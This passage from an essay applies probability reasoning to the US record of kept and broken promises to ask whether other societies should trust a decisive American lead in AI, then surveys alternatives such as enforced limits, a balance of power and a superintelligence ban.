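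Whether 0.40 is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose the society gains 1 unit by trusting a restrained leader and loses 4 by trusting an aggressive one. If $p$ is the probability that he is restrained, trust pays on average only when

$$p > 4(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above 0.80. After a single breach, the leader would have to keep four promises in a row to get there.

Even that threshold is generous, because it assumes that a restrained leader always keeps his word, while in the example he breaks one promise in five. If everything depends on one promise, such as a guarantee against attack, the chance that he will keep it is at most 0.80 even if the society is sure that he is restrained, so with these stakes the society should never rely on his word alone.

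The calculation also assumes that every promise tests the leader. If breaking a promise would start a nuclear war, leaders of both kinds will keep it, so outsiders learn nothing about which kind is in office. American restraint toward North Korea is therefore weak evidence about American intentions. The return of self-government to Japan in 1952 is somewhat better evidence because Japan could not have forced it, although the United States also had strategic reasons for it.

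Counting related cases separately can exaggerate the evidence they provide. Three independent breaches would lower the probability of a restrained leader from 0.50 to about 0.04. If all three followed from one decision, they should count as a single breach and lower it only to 0.25. Iran and Guatemala are related cases, because the same president, secretary of state and CIA director were behind both, and Eisenhower approved the Guatemalan operation in the month of the Iranian coup. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 also came from a single administration. Kept promises can be related too, as when one government department routinely renews dozens of similar agreements.

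Elections weaken the inference further. Suppose each new leader has a 20% chance of being the opposite type from the one before. A society certain that it faces a restrained leader should lower its estimate of that probability to 0.80 after one change of leader and 0.68 after two. A society that starts at 0.25 should raise its estimate to 0.35 and then 0.41. Both estimates move toward 0.50, so Eisenhower's coups and Carter's decision to give up the Panama Canal are weak evidence about the character of a president elected in 2028. But even a society that disregarded all past wrongs would only return to 0.50, well short of what it needs. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won an AI race might become internally unstable, which would make sudden changes of type more likely.

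Some causes of broken promises remain when a president leaves office. Secrecy, broad presidential war powers and voters' indifference to foreigners have persisted through every administration since the 1940s. Presidents of both parties overthrew governments or tried to, which suggests that individual leaders deserve less of the blame than they get in the example. To that extent, old cases deserve more weight than the drift toward 0.50 implies.

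The probabilities of a breach could also change, because the 0.2 and 0.6 are for leaders who still had to worry about casualties and retaliation. If a decisive AI lead raised them to 0.4 and 0.9, a society that was 80% sure of facing a restrained leader should expect only a 50% chance that he would keep a given promise.

### Objections to relying on the record

Defenders of an American lead can say that the Cold War was exceptional. The United States faced a nuclear-armed rival that was also overthrowing governments, and its officials feared losing. Historians have documented far fewer American plots against elected governments since 1991, which gives this argument some support, although many of the relevant files are still closed.

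Rivalry with the Soviet Union is a reason to discount the coups of the 1950s somewhat, but not to remove them from the evidence. The United States was overriding weak governments before it had a Soviet rival. It occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934, and in 1917 a force under American officers dissolved the Haitian legislature, which had rejected a constitution that let foreigners own land. American military interventions also became more frequent after the Cold War. And the AI proposals begin with another contest, this time against China. If rivalry excuses broken promises, a country has little reason to rely on promises made during that contest, and its best evidence about what would follow an American victory is the period after 1991, which includes the interventions in Iraq and Libya.

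A stronger argument is that somebody may win the race, and an illiberal winner would be worse. In the numerical example, refusing to trust the leader cost nothing. Suppose instead that refusal leaves the society at the mercy of a harsher power and costs it 3 units. Trusting the American leader is then the better choice whenever

$$p - 4(1-p) > -3$$

which requires $p$ to be only above 0.20. After one breach it is 0.25, so the society should accept. It would still expect to lose 2.75 units on average and would have no reason to call the leader trustworthy. A large part of the disagreement about an American lead comes from treating these two judgements as one.

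The argument depends on the figure of 3 and on there being only two choices. The evidence on how China would treat foreigners under its control is thin, so nobody can estimate that figure with much confidence. It would also differ by country, since Taiwan has far more to fear from Beijing than from Washington, while Cuba has suffered mainly from Washington. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither China nor the United States can achieve true technological dominance, in which case nobody has to choose which of them should dominate.

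Many of those who insist on the choice also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Scale AI's Alexandr Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI War". It also observes that the story of a race benefits AI companies. Their interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it does not make the story false.

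Some liberals object that Trump's governments do not represent liberalism, and many liberals at home and abroad condemned his decisions to abandon the Iran nuclear deal, seize Nicolás Maduro and attack Iran during negotiations. Without those decisions the record since 1991 would look a good deal better, but it would still include the invasion of Iraq under George W. Bush and the overthrow of Muammar Gaddafi under Barack Obama, whom few people would call unrepresentative of liberalism.

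Critics reply that liberal states can elect such governments, and that the United States has done so twice. A foreign society that accepts a permanent American lead accepts every president Americans will ever choose, including the ones it finds embarrassing. If a government stopped counting as liberal whenever it behaved badly abroad, liberal restraint would be true by definition, and foreigners could not know in advance whether they were dealing with a liberal government.

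Other liberal states, such as Canada or Denmark, might be safer holders of a decisive lead, but none of them is likely to have one. Tom Tugendhat and Christopher Ahlberg argue in *The Two Empires of AI* that only the United States and China have enough expert talent, energy and money to build and run frontier AI independently. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google and would come under American export controls in a crisis. Tugendhat, a former British security minister, is hardly anti-American, yet he and Ahlberg interpret Maduro's removal and the American threats to Iran as signs of "a new imperial age". They evidently do not expect the next election to reverse this change.

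The last objection is that non-liberal rulers cite American coups and invasions partly to protect themselves from their own people. A ruler who calls every protester a foreign agent is abusing the record. Iran's government has invoked the 1953 coup against Mossadegh for decades, although Ayatollah Kashani and other clerics had turned against him before it happened. Ruhollah Khomeini, who founded the Islamic Republic, later said that Mossadegh was not even a Muslim.

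But his motives do not change what is in the documents, and some of his opponents draw on the same history. The Iranian lawyer Shirin Ebadi, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2003, warned in 2005 that an American attack would give Iran's rulers an excuse to crush human rights groups. During the Israeli bombing of June 2025, she and other Iranian dissidents called for the war to end and for their rulers to step down. People from non-liberal societies do not all view the record the same way, however. The Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, who won the same prize in 2010 while in prison, supported the invasion of Iraq and defended America's major wars as ethically justified.

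Baier suggests asking what one party entrusts to another. A ruler facing an American lead mostly risks his office, while his people risk their lives, their incomes and their chance of better government. A promise not to bomb cities or cut off medicine would protect the people whether or not the ruler deserved to survive, while a promise of complete noninterference would also protect the ruler, perhaps at the people's expense. The harm that sanctions and wars have done to civilians is therefore a reason for the people to want the narrower promise, even if they would be glad to lose their government.

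### Who would accept an American lead, and on what terms

Aschenbrenner and, with more reservations, Amodei would accept an American-led advantage because they consider a Chinese one more dangerous. Wang took the same position in his advertisement. Liu, who died in 2017, held a view of American wars that suggests he might have agreed. People who hold this position judge the American record only against the likely behaviour of others, so further examples of American misconduct rarely change their minds.

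Others might accept a lead if something enforced its limits. Patell and Guest do not campaign for this, but it would require the sort of devices they examine, such as keeping American chips under another country's control. Jake Sotiriadis wants published rules and durable access for trusted partners, though these would do little for countries that are not partners. Ahmad's main complaint is that Washington can change its terms by memo. In July 2025 the Trump administration set a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and he sees the sovereignty it offers other countries as a gift it can revoke. Terms it could not revoke would answer much of that complaint, but the United States has never agreed to a penalty large enough to make such terms credible.

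If a society finds the record discouraging and doubts that anyone can enforce such limits, it has reason to prefer a balance of power. Mazarr wants the United States and China each to keep the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from gaining a monopoly. Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, who became India's foreign minister in 2019, argued in *The India Way* (2020) for a multipolar world in which India works with several powers at once. Vietnam, which has fought both the United States and China, has a similar policy. Its 2019 defence white paper rules out military alliances, foreign bases and siding with one country against another, and in 2023 it raised its relations with Washington to the same formal rank as those with Beijing.

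Many governments are hedging over AI too. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries joined China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as founding members. Perfil's *Gobernanza de la IA*, by the Argentine political scientist Gretel Ledo, lists Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia among them, as well as Russia and Cuba. Venezuela also joined, six months after the United States seized its president and began pressing his successor to loosen ties with China. Membership does not show that these governments trust China. Ledo is wary of both the United States and China, and notes that China's open models come with cloud services, chips and data practices that follow Chinese standards.

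Hedging may become more difficult. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* reports that states and companies could once combine American and Chinese components, but both governments are now making this harder. A balance between two powers also does not guarantee smaller countries much protection. The coups in Iran, Guatemala and Chile took place during the Cold War, which was such a balance. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

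Some people oppose a decisive AI lead for anyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit was not writing about AI, but his argument in *Republicanism* (1997) supports them. He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not stop him. Applied to countries, this means that even a perfect American record of kept promises would not make a decisive lead acceptable, because the objection is to anyone having that much power, however they are likely to use it.

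The Brazilian writer Tica Moreno reaches a similar position on political grounds in Aliran's *The geopolitics of AI and the US project of domination* (2026). She describes American interference in Latin America as imperialist aggression, counts the technology companies as part of it, and wants to turn the defence of digital sovereignty into a popular struggle. She objects to American dominance in particular, so she addresses a narrower question than Pettit does.

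In October 2025, Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the statement. A ban would rule out a decisive lead, so non-liberal societies would not have to trust whoever developed superintelligence first. It would need inspectors with access to data centres in both the United States and China, and neither government has agreed to let them in.
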